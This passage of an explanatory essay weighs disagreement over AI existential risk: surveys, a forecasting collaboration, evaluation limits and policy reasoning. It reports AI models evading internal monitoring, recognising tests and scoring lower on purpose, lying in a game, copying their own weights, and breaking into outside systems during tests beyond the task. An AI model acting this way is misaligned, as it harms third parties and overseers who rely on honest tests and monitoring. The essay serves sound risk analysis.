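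That matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. People still direct that research, so AI is not yet improving itself on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor also maintain that even if it did, this wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles in the outside world. For the same reason, they say, a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. Their position is consistent,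 but it means that even very fast progress in the laboratory can hardly count as evidence against it.

The Hugging Face breach is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They hold that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, yet the agents that broke in were still under evaluation at OpenAI, and the breach did not depend on any customer adopting them. Their preferred controls also work only where companies apply them. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that two outside researchers found several ways for an AI agent to avoid the company's internal monitoring. When their tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage when models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since closed that gap, which is the kind of ordinary repair Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But companies can learn this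 way only from failures they can recover from.

### Where the arguments collide

Koçak and colleagues tried to measure where optimists and pessimists disagree. They used 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, and broke this down into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared their work and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

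For three topics, the models then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They counted a pair as contradictory if the same person could not hold both. In each contradictory pair, they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Topic | Pairs compared | Contradictory pairs | Roots about causes | Roots about forecasts | Roots about current facts |
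|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82.0% | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 36.9% | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 25.7% | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% |

Speakers on existential risk cited current facts more than forecasts, but their root disagreements were more often about forecasts. Facts made up 38.6% of the premises and 19.0% of the root disagreements, while forecasts made up 10.7% and 25.7%. Value judgements accounted for another 11.1% of the root disagreements, so few of these disputes come down to one side caring less about human survival.

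Disagreements about jobs and relationships leave more room for both sides to be right than disagreements about extinction do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI or automation to eliminate jobs. Altman thinks society will become much richer and new jobs will appear, while Dalio fears that the gains will widen inequality and wants an emergency plan. A government could act on Dalio's worry without rejecting Altman's optimism. Compromise is much harder when one side believes the danger of extinction is unfounded speculation.

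The study's main example on existential risk compares LeCun with Yampolskiy. LeCun concluded that people have overstated the catastrophic risks and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, and compared permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. The study used models to identify seven disagreements between the two, including three root disagreements.

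LeCun and Yampolskiy have three basic disagreements. The first is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. LeCun imagines building a system as smart as a cat and adding guardrails as later systems get smarter, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep learning and eventually modify themselves. Their four other disagreements follow from this one, including whether guardrails can guarantee obedience and whether making AI better also makes it safer. The second basic disagreement is whether good AI systems could contain a rogue one before the damage became permanent. The third is whether people can learn anything from the history of countermeasures about a danger that allows no second chance. The second and third both depend on Yampolskiy's premise that a failure could be permanent, so the dispute is largely about how fast AI will improve and whether people could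 recover from a failure.

However, someone could agree both with Yampolskiy that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and with LeCun that the risk is manageable. Airlines, for example, manage the risk of crashes even though nobody can guarantee that aircraft will never crash. The 82.0% figure therefore depends on how strictly the models interpret each conclusion.

Koçak and colleagues checked only part of this process by hand. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. But they worked from the models' summaries rather than the interviews, so they could not have caught anything a summary left out. They also checked only the extraction of arguments, not the later judgements about which ones conflicted. The models also had to infer unstated premises, and 76.0% of conclusions depended on at least one. The thousands of pairs on existential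 risk come from only 193 conclusions, all by guests whom one podcast host chose to interview. The statistical analysis accounts for the repeated use of the same conclusions, but not for any differences between podcast guests and AI experts in general.

A second example involves a kind of disagreement that fits the five labels poorly. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk as untestable, while Eliezer Yudkowsky describes specific steps by which an AI could deceive its operators and escape. Their main dispute is about what should count as evidence when the event has not happened, but the models classified it as factual.

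### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

Field found some support for this explanation among 111 AI experts, mostly academics, whose answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, believe people can always switch it off, and think others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the second see AI as an agent that may become uncontrollable, because they believe sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

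These are clusters of opinions, not two separate camps of people. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Responses to the AI Impacts survey showed a similar combination.

Few respondents knew the standard ideas of AI safety. Field's detailed results show that 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the abstract gives this figure as the share who had heard of it. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the ideas tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

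Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation also doesn't show which came first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the same Cambridge fellowship programme as Field. They knew the vocabulary from their work and were far less likely than academics to think the risks overstated, so even this small group could account for much of such a weak correlation.

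Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a more mixed picture. Before the event, held at Harvard, people who knew little about existential risk from AI gave roughly the same estimates of it as people who knew a lot, so unfamiliarity had not made them sceptical. Afterwards, 60% of the 15 people with little prior familiarity had raised their estimates and none had lowered them. Across all 89 participants, the average rose by six percentage points. Hearing the arguments can therefore affect people who are new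 to them, but this self-selected audience was not a sample of experts, and its new opinions may not have lasted.

### Two months of argument

The adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023 is a better test of whether sceptics change their minds once they know the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, mainly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The sceptics read essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Both groups debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant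 spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but much of that fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how politicians and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release.

The two groups don't seem to have stayed so far apart mainly because they misunderstood each other. Each could state the other's arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, though the sceptics' summaries strikingly left out the idea that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Unfamiliarity can hardly explain the doubts of people who had studied the subject for 80 hours, but it may explain more of the doubts among researchers who have never given it much thought.

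The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The organisers selected 33 of about 250 ideas for quick forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

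That effect is small, partly because someone who is very confident cannot consistently expect any future event to change their mind much. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of rising to 1%, and only if the estimate would otherwise fall to zero.

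The two groups were also waiting for different evidence. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics were looking for evidence of lethal technologies or harmful attempts by AI to gain power. The Hugging Face breach is the kind of real-world demonstration that the sceptics said could influence them, although breaking into another company's systems is not the same as self-copying or avoiding shutdown.

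Much of their disagreement was about timing. Participants estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median estimate was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of terrible outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Several sceptics also found the risk this century worryingly high, even though their own estimates of it were low.

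The two groups based their dates on different assumptions about history. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned noted that other large mammals often went extinct when humans arrived. The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader suggested that they had to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too.

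That reply would be stronger if superforecasters had a track record on questions like this, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem in their exchange with Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Alexander treats recursive self-improvement as central to the dispute, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it in their essay because they don't think it would change the outcome. They read his reply on forecasting and persuasion several times and still couldn't tell where they agreed, because they found it so hard to relate to their own claims. They think each side's assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence reinforce one another, which makes it hard to settle any single point on its own.

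Other people's opinions may influence people as much as any one argument does. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers think participants would probably take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, though people may also defer to those around them.

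## Why is the evidence about a future catastrophe so hard to settle?

The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views after two months of argument, partly because neither side had evidence strong enough to persuade the other. Someone who doubts that sexual deepfakes do harm can look at a fake and speak to its victim, but the only evidence on whether AI could escape human control is indirect, and nearly all of it leaves room for doubt.

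### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers studying extreme AI risks usually start with a possible cause and work forward to a harm that nobody has seen, whereas investigators of present-day harms usually have a case whose cause they can trace.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' accounts and incident reports | That a harm happened, and often how | How common it is |
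| Court records | What a company knew and did, if the case gets that far | Whether the case is typical |
| Surveys of victims | A rate for a whole population | Harm that victims never discovered |
| Theory | How a catastrophe could come about | How likely it is |
| Analogy | What happened with something similar | Whether AI is similar in the way that matters |
| Laboratory tests | That a system can do something under set conditions | That it will do so in ordinary use |
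| Forecasts | What informed people expect | Whether they are right, until the date has passed |
| Near misses | That a failure can happen outside the laboratory | How close it came to something far worse |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes the evidence as uneven. There is now solid empirical evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of weaknesses in cybersecurity, while the case for risks from future abilities relies on modelling, controlled experiments and theory. The evidence is therefore stronger for some extreme risks than for others. Someone predicting that a cyberattack will cripple a country's banks can at least extrapolate from attacks that criminals have already carried out with AI's help, but there are no comparable events to support a prediction that AI will take control.

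Theory and analogy do little to close that gap. Instrumental convergence explains why a system might resist being switched off, but it doesn't give a probability. No one can tell from history whether LeCun's turbojet or the concerned forecasters' extinct mammals are the better comparison, so people can choose the one that suits what they already believe.

Experiments are more concrete, but people can also interpret them in opposite ways. In one that Bengio and colleagues describe, a game-playing AI explained its failure to answer another player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. In another, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) as if they were its own, and the model copied them to new servers. But models at the time could not reliably complete other steps they would need to copy themselves in the real world,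 such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Worried readers see the beginnings of a dangerous ability in such results, while others think the set-up was contrived and the system would fail outside it.

### Counting harm that has already happened

The evidence on present-day harm also has large gaps. Cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. The ten-country survey on fake intimate images is unusual in giving a rate, but it misses victims who never found out that such images of them existed.

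Incident databases are meant to keep a more regular record. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm and near-harm, mostly from the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that scans news articles automatically. Such collections can show that the same failure recurs in different places, but not how often it happens, because they include only what somebody has noticed and reported, and only the companies know how many times people used a system without trouble. If the number of entries doubles, the cause might be more harm, more use of AI, or more journalists covering it. Hidden harms such as biased hiring will often not appear.

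Court records cover far fewer cases but in much more depth. A judge can order a company to hand over internal messages, and witnesses testify under oath. But a complaint contains only allegations, and many lawsuits end in a settlement without any finding about what happened. Court cases also over-represent people who knew they had suffered harm, could identify a defendant and found a lawyer.

Even so, poor measurement matters less when nobody disputes that the harm exists. A government can decide that deepfakes are too common without knowing how many there are.

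### No past cases from which to take a rate

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting earlier fires. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no cases to count, and their absence is surprisingly weak evidence about how likely one is.

ChatGPT was released about four years ago. If the chance of catastrophe had been 1% in each year since, the probability of getting through all four without one would have been about 96%. With a yearly chance of 0.01%, it would have been 99.96%. Four years without a catastrophe are almost equally likely in both cases, so we cannot use them to tell which figure is right, although one is a hundred times the other. Even with a yearly chance of 50%, we would have had a 6% chance of getting this far.

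That calculation also assumes the risk stays the same each year. If the risk grows as AI becomes more capable, safe years with weaker systems are an even poorer guide to the risk from stronger ones.

Engineers face a similar problem with nuclear reactors, since there have been too few meltdowns to estimate the risk from past accidents alone. Instead, they measure how often individual pumps and valves fail, then calculate which combinations of failures would cause an accident. Nobody can yet do this for a frontier model, because developers train it instead of assembling it from parts with known failure rates, they understand its inner workings poorly, and new abilities sometimes appear without warning.

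### The evidence dilemma and the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to give them a shared account of the evidence. Bengio chairs it, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the 2026 edition. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The countries included China but not the United States.

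The contributors disagreed about a good deal. Hinton, Russell and Narayanan were senior advisers, and Kapoor was in the writing group. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers, though the writers had the final say. The report recommends no policies, and the national representatives gave only technical feedback, so taking part did not commit their governments to anything.

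The writers organised the report around the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma arises because AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to gather. Acting too early can do lasting damage if a government entrenches a measure that doesn't work. The choice is hardest where there is the least scientific evidence, which is why the writers narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition. Identifying the dilemma doesn't settle what to do, because which mistake is worse depends on the rule a government uses for deciding under uncertainty.

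Bengio and colleagues found that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be. Bengio and colleagues traced the disagreement to what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them. Existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but could not cause a loss of control. They failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles.

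The writers limited that judgement to the systems of 2025. They said there was too little evidence to determine whether the behaviour seen so far would become dangerous. The report came out in February 2026 and covered research published before December 2025. At that time, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The length of task they could handle had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Even if that pace did not increase, the length would more than triple by December 2026.

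### Why tests settle so little

Pre-release tests are the most direct evidence anyone has about a new model, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how a model performs in tests and how useful or risky it is in practice. Test results can overstate or understate both its usefulness and its risk.

A model may do better on a test than it would at real work. METR's best-known measure estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, counted in the time they take a human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks (64) in the main collection behind this measure have public solutions, which models were almost certainly trained on. It is unclear how many of those 64 are among the 97 tasks that METR used from the collection.

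A test can also be too easy to reveal how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

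When a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test is "saturated" and people have to rely on judgement. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by the time of its February 2026 risk report, so the report's conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low, but said the report did not adequately support it.

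Testing a model's aims is harder still, because the result means little unless the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Leading models now regularly recognise tests. When OpenAI's o3 was given tasks that made no sense, it wrote in its reasoning that they might be a test. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

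Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and a test catches nine in ten dangerous models while passing every safe one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. But if most dangerous models recognise the test and it catches only two in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. A sceptic who began at 0.1% would end at about 0.08%. The weaker test leaves both estimates close to where they started and still about a hundred times apart.

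Nobody knows how often tests catch AI systems that might try to undermine human control. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might do so. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she adds that when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists assessing loss-of-control risk as work researchers still need to do. Monitoring models in use cannot fully make up for weak tests, because frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

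### The near misses of 2026

Incidents that affect the outside world ought to be more persuasive than tests, and several happened in 2026 besides the Hugging Face break-in. In four of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

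Misconfiguration cannot explain a fifth case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while the model tried to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In all five cases, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

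Anthropic itself has interpreted such incidents in two ways. It told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* among several complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

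An unworried reader can point out that these models had been set to hack with their safeguards off, and that nothing catastrophic followed, while a worried one can reply that nobody had asked them to attack outsiders. Investigators can measure the distance between two aircraft that nearly collide, but there is no equivalent way to measure how far these incidents were from a loss of control.

Even counting the incidents was difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

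These numbers give a rate of 21% for the British test and about one in 120 million for Anthropic's wider search. Neither rate measures how often a model would behave dangerously in ordinary use, because the British test was a single exercise without safeguards, and Anthropic's search included a vast number of transcripts in which the model probably had no way to reach the internet.

### Evidence that stays inside companies

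The companies that build frontier models hold most of the evidence about them, including transcripts, monitoring records and unreleased models. They have commercial reasons to keep much of this private.

An outside evaluator may be allowed to see a company's internal evidence but not to publish it. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, then removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That could be a safety reason, a commercial one or both. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement of that evidence.

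Full publication might not have settled the matter either. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

Companies can also be unaware of their own failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automated filters that look for dangerous material) protecting against chemical and biological misuse.

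Outside reviews take time, and the models change while the reviewers work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only over four weeks ending in mid-March. Three months later, METR was testing Mythos 5, which solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

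Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers models up to 15 July, shows how these difficulties combine. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

Anthropic divided its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment the company considers more plausible. This argument is easier to challenge than a bare assurance of safety, but some of the supporting claims are only that something is "somewhat unlikely", which no single observation could disprove. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more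 often than it believes.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

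Readers who aren't worried can accurately cite this review in support of their view, because independent specialists who had seen non-public material agreed that the risk was low, as METR had with Anthropic's earlier reports. Failing to rule out misalignment is also different from finding it, and a company may never be able to prove that a model has no hidden aims.

A worried reader can cite the same review just as accurately. The main reason for thinking the risk low is that current models have limited ability, and companies are spending enormous sums to make them more capable. If the next model is much more capable, that reason will be weaker, and the review offers little assurance that alignment training or safeguards would keep the risk low instead. The two readers agree about the models of July 2026, so their disagreement is over the models that come next.

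Jurkovic and colleagues also describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had relied on models' limited abilities in an earlier risk assessment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), partly because those models were not capable enough to be very dangerous.

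When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it warned that models' ability to recognise tests might be weakening the results of alignment assessments. It also drew some confidence from the model's weeks in public use without a major incident. However, an early version of the model had broken into a real system in January, during a test rather than in public use, and Anthropic did not find out until August.

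People can limit such arguments by agreeing in advance what evidence would be alarming. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said the models might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based that decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

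## How can a government decide when experts dispute the probability?

A company can set its own threshold for alarm and decide when a model has crossed it. A government has to justify a safety rule to the people who will pay for it, and some of them will believe the experts who think the danger is slight. Officials usually justify such a rule by comparing its cost with the harm it should prevent:

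*benefit = probability of the loss × size of the loss × share of the risk the rule removes*

In an invented example, an AI safety rule costs $20 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause $10 trillion in damage. The rule would be worth $1 trillion if the catastrophe were otherwise certain, so it breaks even at a probability of 2%. A fraud programme in the same example costs $100 million a year and prevents a quarter of the $1 billion that investigators have measured in annual losses from AI-assisted scams.

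| Measure | Assumption | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety rule | Probability of 0.1% | $1 billion | −$19 billion |
| AI safety rule | Probability of 2% | $20 billion | 0 |
| AI safety rule | Probability of 10% | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| Fraud programme | True losses 20% below the measurement | $200 million | $100 million |
| Fraud programme | True losses 20% above the measurement | $300 million | $200 million |

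The fraud programme would still be worthwhile if the measurement of losses were off by 20%, because it pays for itself unless true losses are below $400 million. Whether the AI rule is worthwhile, however, depends on which expert the government believes. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration gave estimates of 0.12% and 20%, on either side of the 2% threshold, though they were estimating a much worse event than this one.

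The other two numbers in the formula are also open to dispute. At a probability of 10%, a rule that removed only a hundredth of the risk would save $10 billion, half its cost. Someone who valued the loss at $1,000 trillion, because it included human extinction, would approve the original rule at any probability above 0.02%, including the sceptics' 0.12%.

### The case for leaving the probabilities out

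Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use probabilities of existential catastrophe in such calculations at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept forecasting as research and as something that might help companies. But they argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts open-weight models because of a 10% risk, it has to be able to explain that figure to the people who lose by the restriction.

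They identify three ways to justify such a number and argue that all of them fail. Past cases cannot supply the number, because suggested comparisons for AI, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Scientists can sometimes use theory instead. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how people govern them, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

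That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might engage in, with no quantitative models behind it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government would struggle to use track records to decide which forecasters to trust about very rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another is just as good but never goes below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. To be 95% sure that the first would get the better score, a government would have to compare about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

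Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because AI research and forecasting may attract people who already expect AI to be transformative or dangerous. One scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. That incentive hardly applied to the tournament's long-range questions, which the organisers scored differently. They set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for legislators, but it isn't evidence of whether the estimates are too high or too low.

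Finally, they consider what happens when a government multiplies a doubtful probability by an enormous loss. If billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything they might lose by believing.

### Doing nothing also assumes a probability

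Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that suit a range of risk estimates and argued that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, asked what range they meant and how large an increase they expected. He also replied that calling a risk "negligible" is itself a forecast. A reader who commented on their essay similarly argued that if the risk is so uncertain, a good policy should also help in the case where it turns out to be high.

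A government that rejects the hypothetical $20 billion rule acts as though the probability is below 2%, even if it never states a figure. It could instead reject the rule on the principle that whoever wants a restriction must prove the need for it. That position is coherent, but a government that holds it will sometimes turn down rules worth having.

In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. It argued that generally intelligent AI seemed remote and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Sixteen months later, METR attributed most of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI's help with research. Because Brookings didn't state the probability behind its advice, readers can't tell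 how far that advice should now change.

Mistakes are also easier to find in numerical estimates than in phrases like "very unlikely", and Hickman's own essay contains an example. Its hypothetical sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the sceptic's current estimate should be at least ten times higher.

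Even a coherent estimate may be the wrong number for the formula. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk. The risk from a large asteroid might be close to zero because people would try to deflect it, but that is no reason to give up on deflection. Similarly, an expert who puts the risk from AI at 5% may already be assuming that governments will step in. Climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody cuts emissions, but AI development without any safety work is much harder to describe, because companies want products that follow instructions.

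### Precaution and its own risks

In its strictest form, the precautionary principle forbids anything that might endanger the public until the people who want to do it prove that it is safe. This seems to let a government act without knowing the probability of harm, but Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejected this version because it "leads in no direction at all". Every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing. Halting AI development might prevent a catastrophe but might also delay a life-saving drug, so the principle forbids both halting and carrying on.

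*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of nuclear power. It argues that regulation made nuclear power too expensive, and that more plants would probably have prevented hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

The European Union uses a milder version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. The code of practice for general-purpose AI under the AI Act invokes it. This version answers Sunstein's objection, but applying it still requires an estimate of the probability that experts dispute.

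Some scholars would reserve the principle for catastrophes whose harm is effectively infinite. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of advanced AI could be just as large, since it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. That is a good reason to leave infinite values out of the calculation, but delaying AI too long and allowing it too soon are still not equally serious mistakes. A government can usually reverse a delay, although some people may have died in the meantime for want of a cure, while no one could reverse a permanent loss of control over AI.

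Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution either. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight Institute, they argue that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. An emergency order against releasing a model that criminals might misuse would do all three. The concern about responsibility is weaker for loss of control, because the developer is an obvious party to hold responsible if an AI escapes from the developer's own servers.

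### How much risk AI adds

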